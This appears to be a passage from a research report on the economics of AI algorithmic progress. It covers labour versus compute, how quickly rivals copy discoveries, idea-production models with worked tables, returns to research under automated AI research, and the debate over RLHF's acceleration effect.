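The alternative view is that progress depends mainly on people, because chips are useful only when someone knows which experiment to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses research labour as the only purchased input in its simplest model, and later adds experiment compute as a possible bottleneck.

Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their own model in an appendix, with this formula for research input:

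research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

E is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on labour. Anson Ho and Whitfill estimate that α is about 0.67 and r about 0.95 at OpenAI, where staff numbers grew about 1.6-fold a year. With these figures, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The drop is nearly as large as before, even though labour has twice the weight of compute in research, because training compute still contributes directly to the time horizon and staff numbers grew far more slowly than compute. If experiment compute grew fourfold a year, it would account for about 60% of the growth in research input despite its smaller weight.

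Under the formula, a company can also make up for any shortage of compute by hiring. With α at 0.67, a laboratory with a tenth of the experiment compute could do the same amount of research with about three times as many researchers. Hiring might make up for modest shortages. But if each useful experiment needs a minimum amount of both compute and researchers' time, extra researchers without chips would add little. An estimate of α can't distinguish between these cases, because the formula already assumes that one input can replace the other.

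Company budgets provide a rough check on this formula. If it holds, a company trying to get the most research for its money would spend about two dollars on researchers for every dollar on experiment compute. But Epoch AI estimates that staff account for less than a quarter of spending at three AI companies, and at Anthropic, R&D compute alone was about $4.1 billion of an estimated $9.7 billion in spending in 2025. Either labour's weight is now much lower than 0.67 or the formula describes these companies poorly.

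The record of which companies made major innovations can't show whether talent can replace compute, because the companies with the most compute also attract many of the best researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most rivals, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, which helps those companies attract talent.

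DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that made up for limited compute with ingenuity. Its experiments on multi-head latent attention, a technique that saves memory, still took about 4,000 times as much compute as those in the original transformer paper.

The evidence is no better for AI systems that do research. Automated researchers might improve algorithms quickly without more chips if they could make progress with few experiments, but a fixed stock of chips would hold them back if they need experiments as much as people do. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers could plausibly get around such a bottleneck.

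### The transformer and Chinchilla

Compute and labour both affect how soon someone finds an idea. The effect of an early discovery also depends on how soon someone else would have found it. A rival might discover the same idea independently, or copy it from a paper or a former employee, or by working out how a released model was built. It might also train on the leading model's output.

The transformer's history suggests that someone else would have developed something similar. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, the transformer's central component, to a recurrent translation system in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that kept attention but replaced the recurrent network with convolutions, which process many words at once. So several groups were already trying to do without recurrence.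 The transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, so many other groups could have afforded the same experiments.

Nobody knows whether any of those groups would have found a design that improved as much with scale. If convolutional networks had become the standard, researchers might have spent years refining them before trying attention alone.

Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data in January 2020, and no one published a correction until Hoffmann and colleagues did in the Chinchilla paper in March 2022. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the correction took about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so a leading developer could have run them in 2020. Some company may have corrected the mistake privately before March 2022, and outsiders would have had no way to tell.

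Copying a published idea saves developers the search for it, but they may still need a lot of compute to check that it works with their own models. By Barnett's estimates, Meta used 6.6×10²² FLOP on its own scaling-law experiments for Llama 3, more than half as much as the Chinchilla experiments took. DeepSeek introduced its own version of multi-token prediction eight months after researchers at Meta published theirs, and its experiments took 45% as much compute as Meta's. DeepSeek's tests of fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took about a third more compute than those in the original 2022 paper.

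### Reasoning models and how fast rivals copied them

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full chains of reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much.

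DeepSeek's success came partly from its own research. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Once OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek also knew that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since rivals try harder to reach a goal once someone has shown that it is possible.

Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. In the same article, it cautions that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The public dates therefore don't measure how long OpenAI was the only lab with the idea.

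The clearest example of copying with little information is RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of DeepMind's demonstration of a similar system, AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details, which were published on the same day as the team's own paper. The outline was enough to reproduce much of the advance. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

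These delays match a more general estimate that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It found that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind.

Epoch AI points out that a rival who learned every detail of a new model on its release date would still need to train its own, which might take three months. A four-month lag would then leave one month to work out the method and test it. Followers must often be doing something faster, such as improving a model they already have, using ideas they were already developing or training on the leader's output.

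### What distillation adds

Distillation could explain part of the short delay, as Patel argued. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller Qwen models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The smaller models gained a skill that DeepSeek had developed through reinforcement learning, but nobody could learn how to run that training from the examples alone.

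Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. At about 10,000 tokens each, these would provide over 100 billion tokens for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities tenfold. The leading developer can also limit distillation by keeping its best models private.

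Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company budgets. A company that can learn from the leader should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6%, more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai also trails the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models.

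### What the dates cannot show

The delay between open and closed models is measured by comparing their test scores. It reflects independent discovery, copying, distillation and differences in compute, and no public data separate these causes. Followers can also match a capability without adopting every idea behind it. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute much more efficiently than others. Some methods may therefore spread slowly even when capabilities spread quickly.

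Companies usually keep secret when they found an idea, and they never announce some ideas at all. Rivals learn from an announcement, so nobody can observe how long they would have taken to find the idea independently. The cases above are also the famous ones, so they would not include an idea that no rival ever matched, or one that several companies used without telling anyone.

The observed delay still gives a rough lower limit on how long other developers would have taken without the leader, because knowing that an idea works can hardly slow them down. If the first rival matched a model four months after its release, that rival would probably have needed at least four months without it, and perhaps much longer. The delay should be measured to the fastest rival, which may be another closed laboratory, so the figure for open models can be too long. The evidence suggests that others were close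 to a design similar to the transformer. But nobody published the Chinchilla correction for two years, although several companies could have afforded the experiments.

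## What an idea found early does to later capability

When a developer finds an algorithm earlier than anyone otherwise would have, the developer's next models are better than they would have been. Whether models are still better five years later depends on when someone else would have found the idea, whether finding it makes further ideas harder to find, whether better algorithms speed up research, and how much compute the idea needs before it helps.

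One example can illustrate all of these possibilities. Suppose an idea doubles algorithmic efficiency, and training compute grows along the same path whether or not anyone finds the idea early. The figures below are illustrative calculations made for this report, using published growth rates as starting values.

### What a twofold gain is worth in months

If training compute doubles every six months and algorithmic efficiency every eight, effective compute doubles 3.5 times a year, or once every 3.4 months. An idea that doubles effective compute therefore puts the best models 3.4 months ahead of where they would have been.

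The result is similar for time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon grows with effective compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.37. Time horizons have doubled about every seven months, and at that rate a 1.37-fold rise takes 3.2 months.

The same twofold gain gives a shorter lead when the field moves faster. If software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and compute grows fivefold, effective compute doubles every 2.1 months, so the lead lasts that long. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept doubling effective compute every eight months, the lead would be eight months.

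A better algorithm can help quickly because it improves the use of every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI development affects the economy, treats software and hardware differently for this reason.

### If others would have found it later

Suppose a developer finds the idea in January 2027, and others would otherwise have found it in January 2028. Throughout 2027 the best models have twice the effective compute they would have had, which puts them 3.4 months ahead. The lead disappears in January 2028, because from then on algorithms and compute are what they would have been anyway.

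Algorithmic efficiency normally doubles 1.5 times a year, so this one idea, which doubles it once, is worth two-thirds of a normal year's algorithmic progress. Finding it at the start of 2027 gives an early lead but leaves fewer gains to find during the rest of the year. The ordinary path catches up when others would have found the idea, so the lead disappears without any loss of capability.

The early discovery therefore changes the dates of only some milestones. A capability that the field would otherwise have reached in mid-2027 arrives about three months early, while one that it would have reached in 2030 still arrives in 2030.

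This lead lasts until someone else would have found the idea independently, however quickly rivals copy it. If a rival copies it after four months, the rival catches up with the finder, but both are still ahead of where they would have been without the discovery. Observed copying delays give only a rough lower limit on how long the lead lasts.

Nobody knows in advance when someone else would have found the idea, but the calculation also works with probabilities. Suppose the chance of this is the same every month, and the average wait is one year. The expected lead is then 3.4 months at first, 1.3 months after one year, 0.5 months after two years and 0.2 months after three.

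### If nobody else would have found it

If nobody else would ever have found the idea, it doubles the effective compute of every later training run. The lead stays at 3.4 months for as long as growth rates stay the same, because the idea doesn't change how fast compute or other algorithms improve.

The idea replaces more compute as training runs grow. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a twofold gain is like having another 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, when the largest runs use 16 times as much, it is like having another 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP. But adding that much compute then takes no longer than adding the smaller amount did before, so the lead in months is unchanged.

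Even an idea that nobody else would have found can lose some of its value if later ideas overlap with it. Gundlach and colleagues found such overlap among the changes they tested. If later ideas overlap with half of a twofold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, the lasting gain is about 1.4× and the lead falls to 1.7 months.

Finding an idea early could also slow progress in the long run. If the idea works well enough, a whole field may adopt it and stop looking for a better alternative that it would otherwise have found. This is hard to check, because nobody can observe the alternative that researchers didn't pursue.

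### If each idea makes the next one harder to find

Both cases above assume that the early idea has no effect on the search for other ideas. Economists usually assume that it does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research input (labour and experiment compute), and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when research input rises. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work.

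The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas, so it determines what happens to an early lead. If φ is 1, the same research input produces the same percentage improvement. If φ is 0, it adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. If φ is above 1, past progress makes each further percentage improvement easier. *GATE* uses the same equation and calls the case below 1 "fishing out" and the case above 1 "standing on shoulders".

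φ might be below 1 because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and because some gains, such as fuller use of a chip's capacity, have a ceiling. Whoever makes such a gain early leaves less of it for others to find.

A worked example shows how a lead fades. Let λ be 1 and φ be 0, and let research input double every year. Without the early idea, efficiency also doubles every year. The idea raises it from 1 to 2 at the start, and both paths then gain the same absolute amount each year:

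| Year | Research input | Efficiency without the early idea | Efficiency with it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5× |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.25× |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1.125× |

The lead fades even if nobody rediscovers the idea. The same research produces the same absolute gain on both paths, but the path with the early idea starts higher, so it grows by a smaller percentage each year.

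The same thing happens, more slowly, for any φ below 1. Let B = A^(1−φ). The equation then becomes:

dB/dt = (1 − φ) × δ × R^λ

The right-hand side doesn't contain A, so B rises by the same amount each year with or without the early idea, and the absolute gap in B stays constant. In steady growth, B doubles whenever R^λ doubles, so the gap halves relative to B. A small proportional lead in A also halves each time R^λ doubles.

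How long this takes depends on φ. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months without the early idea, and research input grows just fast enough to sustain that rate. A twofold lead then changes as follows:

| φ | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35× | 1.13× | 1.02× |
| 0.5 | 1.55× | 1.31× | 1.11× |
| 0.9 | 1.87× | 1.76× | 1.59× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 2× |

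After four years, the 3.4-month lead shrinks to about two days if φ is 0, but more than two months of it remain if φ is 0.9.

If φ is above 1, the lead grows. For example, suppose φ is 1.5, research input is constant, and efficiency rises from 1 to 4 in one period. A path that starts at 2 reaches about 23 in the same period, so a twofold lead becomes nearly sixfold. But research input into AI has grown for years, so progress should have accelerated sharply if φ were above 1. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did.

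*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1 when they leave out other feedback loops. This evidence suggests that most early ideas lose their effect gradually, but it doesn't show whether the lead they give halves in one year or in five.

Physical and mathematical limits would eventually make even a persistent lead fade. In *GATE*, software efficiency has a maximum, and growth slows proportionally as the logarithmic distance to it shrinks. If φ is 1, efficiency starts out doubling every eight months, and the maximum is 10,000 times the starting level, a twofold lead falls to about 1.4× after six years.

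### If better algorithms also speed up research

The equation above treats research input as something developers supply from outside, but better algorithms might raise it too. A developer that needs half as much compute to train a test model can run twice as many tests, and AI systems that write code or propose experiments add to the work of human researchers.

To include this, suppose that research input rises in proportion to A^h. If h is 0, better algorithms don't help research at all. If h is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research input. Substituting this into the equation raises the exponent on A from φ to φ + λh, so a lead now lasts if φ + λh is at least 1. This condition is the same as:

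r × h ≥ 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ)

Economists call r the return to research. In steady growth, r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. The formula assumes that φ is below 1.

Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need and change nothing else. Anson Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 for labour leaves about 0.33 for experiment compute, so h would be about 0.33. With λ at 1 and φ at 0, a small lead would halve about every 12 months, instead of every eight months without the feedback. But h may be lower, because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest runs. In that case experiments would need more compute as the largest runs grew, and better algorithms would save less.

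#### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of r to predict what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software. In that case h would be about 1, and the threshold would be r = 1. The estimates come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in each field to measure research input:

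| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, the field closest to current AI, and concludes that r is probably above 1. But the range for image recognition extends well below 1, and Forethought cautions that the number of researchers may not measure research effort accurately.

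*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simpler method. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research input. Cunningham and his co-authors take both as threefold a year, so r is 1. They acknowledge that they don't know how developers divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and that the formula may not hold if growth is speeding up. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing much faster.

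The result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress they use. If research input triples every year, the same formula gives:

| Yearly software progress | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.4 |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs | 0.8 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.1 |

The published estimates of software progress are therefore uncertain enough that r could be above or below 1. Anson Ho discusses two opposing corrections in the Epoch AI article that gives his best guess. If software has improved tenfold a year, estimates of r based on threefold progress are too low. But if much of that progress came from using a few scale-dependent algorithms in ever larger runs, rather than from researchers' work, the estimates are too high. He thinks the net effect is unclear, but he leans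 against an extreme acceleration because he expects compute shortages to hold AI researchers back.

An estimate of r alone doesn't show how fast a lead fades while people still do most of the research. An r of 1 is consistent with λ = 1 and φ = 0, where a small lead halves every eight months. It is also consistent with λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, where the lead halves about every 80 months. To tell these cases apart, researchers need separate estimates of λ and φ.

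#### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and his co-authors also estimate how much research productivity rises as AI systems improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, the feedback sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by about 15%, which compounds to a doubling over 4.5 points.

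The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

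A gain of 9% per point compounds to 47% over 4.5 points, which corresponds to an h of about 0.56. With λ at 1 and φ at 0, a small lead would halve every 18 months instead of every eight months. Better algorithms may therefore already make the lead from an early discovery last longer, though not forever. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

The gains from using AI in research may also run out quickly. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model used in the speedrun. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

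#### When AI systems do all the research

Forethought illustrates full automation with an example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the system's efficiency, so two systems can then run on the same hardware. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

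If people find the first doubling before the AI systems start work, the systems skip two months of research and stay two months ahead in both versions, because they follow the same path from a later point. In the slowing version, the fifth doubling takes ten months, so a two-month lead then equals only about a fifth of a doubling. In the accelerating version, the lead soon equals many doublings, until physical limits or a shortage of compute slow progress.

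### If the gain needs more compute

An early idea may also come before developers have enough compute to use it. The extreme formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this case. Algorithmic efficiency A raises capability C only while it is smaller than training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, an early idea can be worth nothing at first. Suppose A and T both start at 1, compute doubles every six months and algorithms every eight. The idea doubles A at the start:

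| Year | T | A without the early idea | A with it | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.4× |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 2× |
| 3 | 64 | 23 | 45 | 2× |

The full gain takes two years to appear. If others would have found the idea after one year, the lead never exceeds 1.4×, or 1.7 months, before it disappears. If algorithms were already four times ahead of compute at the start, the idea would have no effect for four years. If compute stopped growing, the idea might never have an effect.

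The transformer is a good test case because its advantage over older networks grows with scale. Suppose researchers had found it in 2014 instead of 2017. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so typical runs in 2014 were about 70 times smaller than in 2017. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give the transformer a gain of about 77× at 2017 compute levels, but only roughly 15× to 20× at 2014 levels.

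The extreme formula therefore describes the transformer poorly, which would have been very useful three years early. At the growth rates used above, a 15-fold to 20-fold gain in 2014 is a lead of 13 to 15 months. The lead would have risen to about 21 months by 2017 as compute grew, though this figure involves much more extrapolation than the one for 2014. If others would have invented the transformer in 2017 anyway, the lead would have ended then, unless researchers had used the intervening years to find further improvements.

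Other ideas seem to fit the extreme formula better. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Anson Ho suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models the size of GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He notes that researchers could have had both ideas earlier, but needed large models to see whether the ideas worked.

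Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, has described a similar experience with a prototype that year on a recurrent language model, which didn't look promising enough to scale up. He also expected some more advanced methods of human supervision to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than the methods turned out to need. With compute growing fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, so an idea can go that long without having any effect.

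### The argument over RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF also prompted the most direct public argument about whether the effect of finding an idea early fades over time. Christiano and others developed it partly to make AI systems safer, and critics said that it had mainly made them more useful and so sped up AI development. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano replied that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that people would use RLHF, meaning that several groups would have developed it for their own reasons. He also argued that safety research generally accounts for a small part of total progress in capabilities.

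He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

A commenter replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner matters a lot," and added that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Both are partly right in the simplest case, where others would have found the idea later. The early work doesn't affect models built long after others would have caught up, but it does affect what people build or learn in the meantime.

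They also disagreed about how good the alternative to RLHF was. If developers could have trained a chatbot nearly as well on written examples of good conversations, as Christiano believed, RLHF added little even while it was new. For example, if an idea doubles efficiency but the next-best method already gives 1.7×, the idea adds only about 1.18×, a lead of less than a month. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without RLHF and behaved much worse than ChatGPT. That was an inference from outside the company, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from other differences between the two products.

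The larger disagreement was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. The commenter estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano accepted that this might be an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that without the release, very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely, because the new money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and because the release led more companies to compete.

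This case violates the assumption that compute follows a fixed path. A permanent 5% increase in training compute gives a lead of about a week at the growth rates used above, which is close to Christiano's lower figure. The lead would last as long as the extra spending did, even if the training method behind ChatGPT had become standard everywhere. Cunningham and his co-authors include the same effect in their broader model, in which better AI systems earn revenue that pays for more compute, which produces better systems. An early idea could therefore have a lasting effect by attracting money, even if its technical advantage disappeared within a year.

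Christiano argued that some of the acceleration from RLHF would be temporary. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and investment would have risen faster once they found out. He called this an overhang. If he is right, holding back an idea slows progress at first but speeds it up later, narrowing the gap in capability even before anyone else finds the idea.

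The argument for lasting effects is strongest in the work on automated research. Forethought doesn't discuss single ideas, but its model implies that once AI systems do all the research, an early gain would grow whenever r is above 1. Cunningham and his co-authors think current feedback is too weak for such growth, and Anson Ho expects compute to hold it back, though he doesn't rule it out. In the past, when people did nearly all the research, the evidence on φ favours an early lead that fades.

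### Which estimates bear on which case

The eight-month doubling time converts a twofold gain into months, but it can't show whether the lead will last. Three very different histories could produce exactly the same trend:

- Research input doubles every eight months, with λ = 1 and φ = 0. A small lead halves every eight months.
- Research input is constant and φ is 1. A lead lasts forever.
- Researchers find each idea on a fixed date, whoever looks for it. A lead ends on the date when others would have found the idea.

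A researcher who collected models from any of these histories would measure an eight-month doubling time. If compute doubled every six months, the researcher would attribute 43% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute to algorithms in all three. Shapley values calculated from the data would also match, because they divide the gains that happened and don't depend on when someone else would have made them.

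Other kinds of evidence do bear on the choice:

| What determines the effect | Most relevant evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| When others would have found the idea | Independent discoveries and the time rivals took to copy | Months to a few years for the known cases |
| Whether ideas get harder to find (φ) | Studies of research effort and output | φ below 1, so leads fade |
| Whether better algorithms speed up research (r × h) | Estimates of r, and surveys of how much AI helps researchers | Below 1 at present, with wide uncertainty |
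| Whether the gain needs scale | Ablations at several compute levels | Large for the transformer, small for most other tested changes |

The evidence in the second and third rows relies on poor measures of research input. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors propose that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. The results would help estimate λ and the roles of labour and compute. Estimating φ would also require comparing how much progress the same research input produces before and after a large algorithmic gain.
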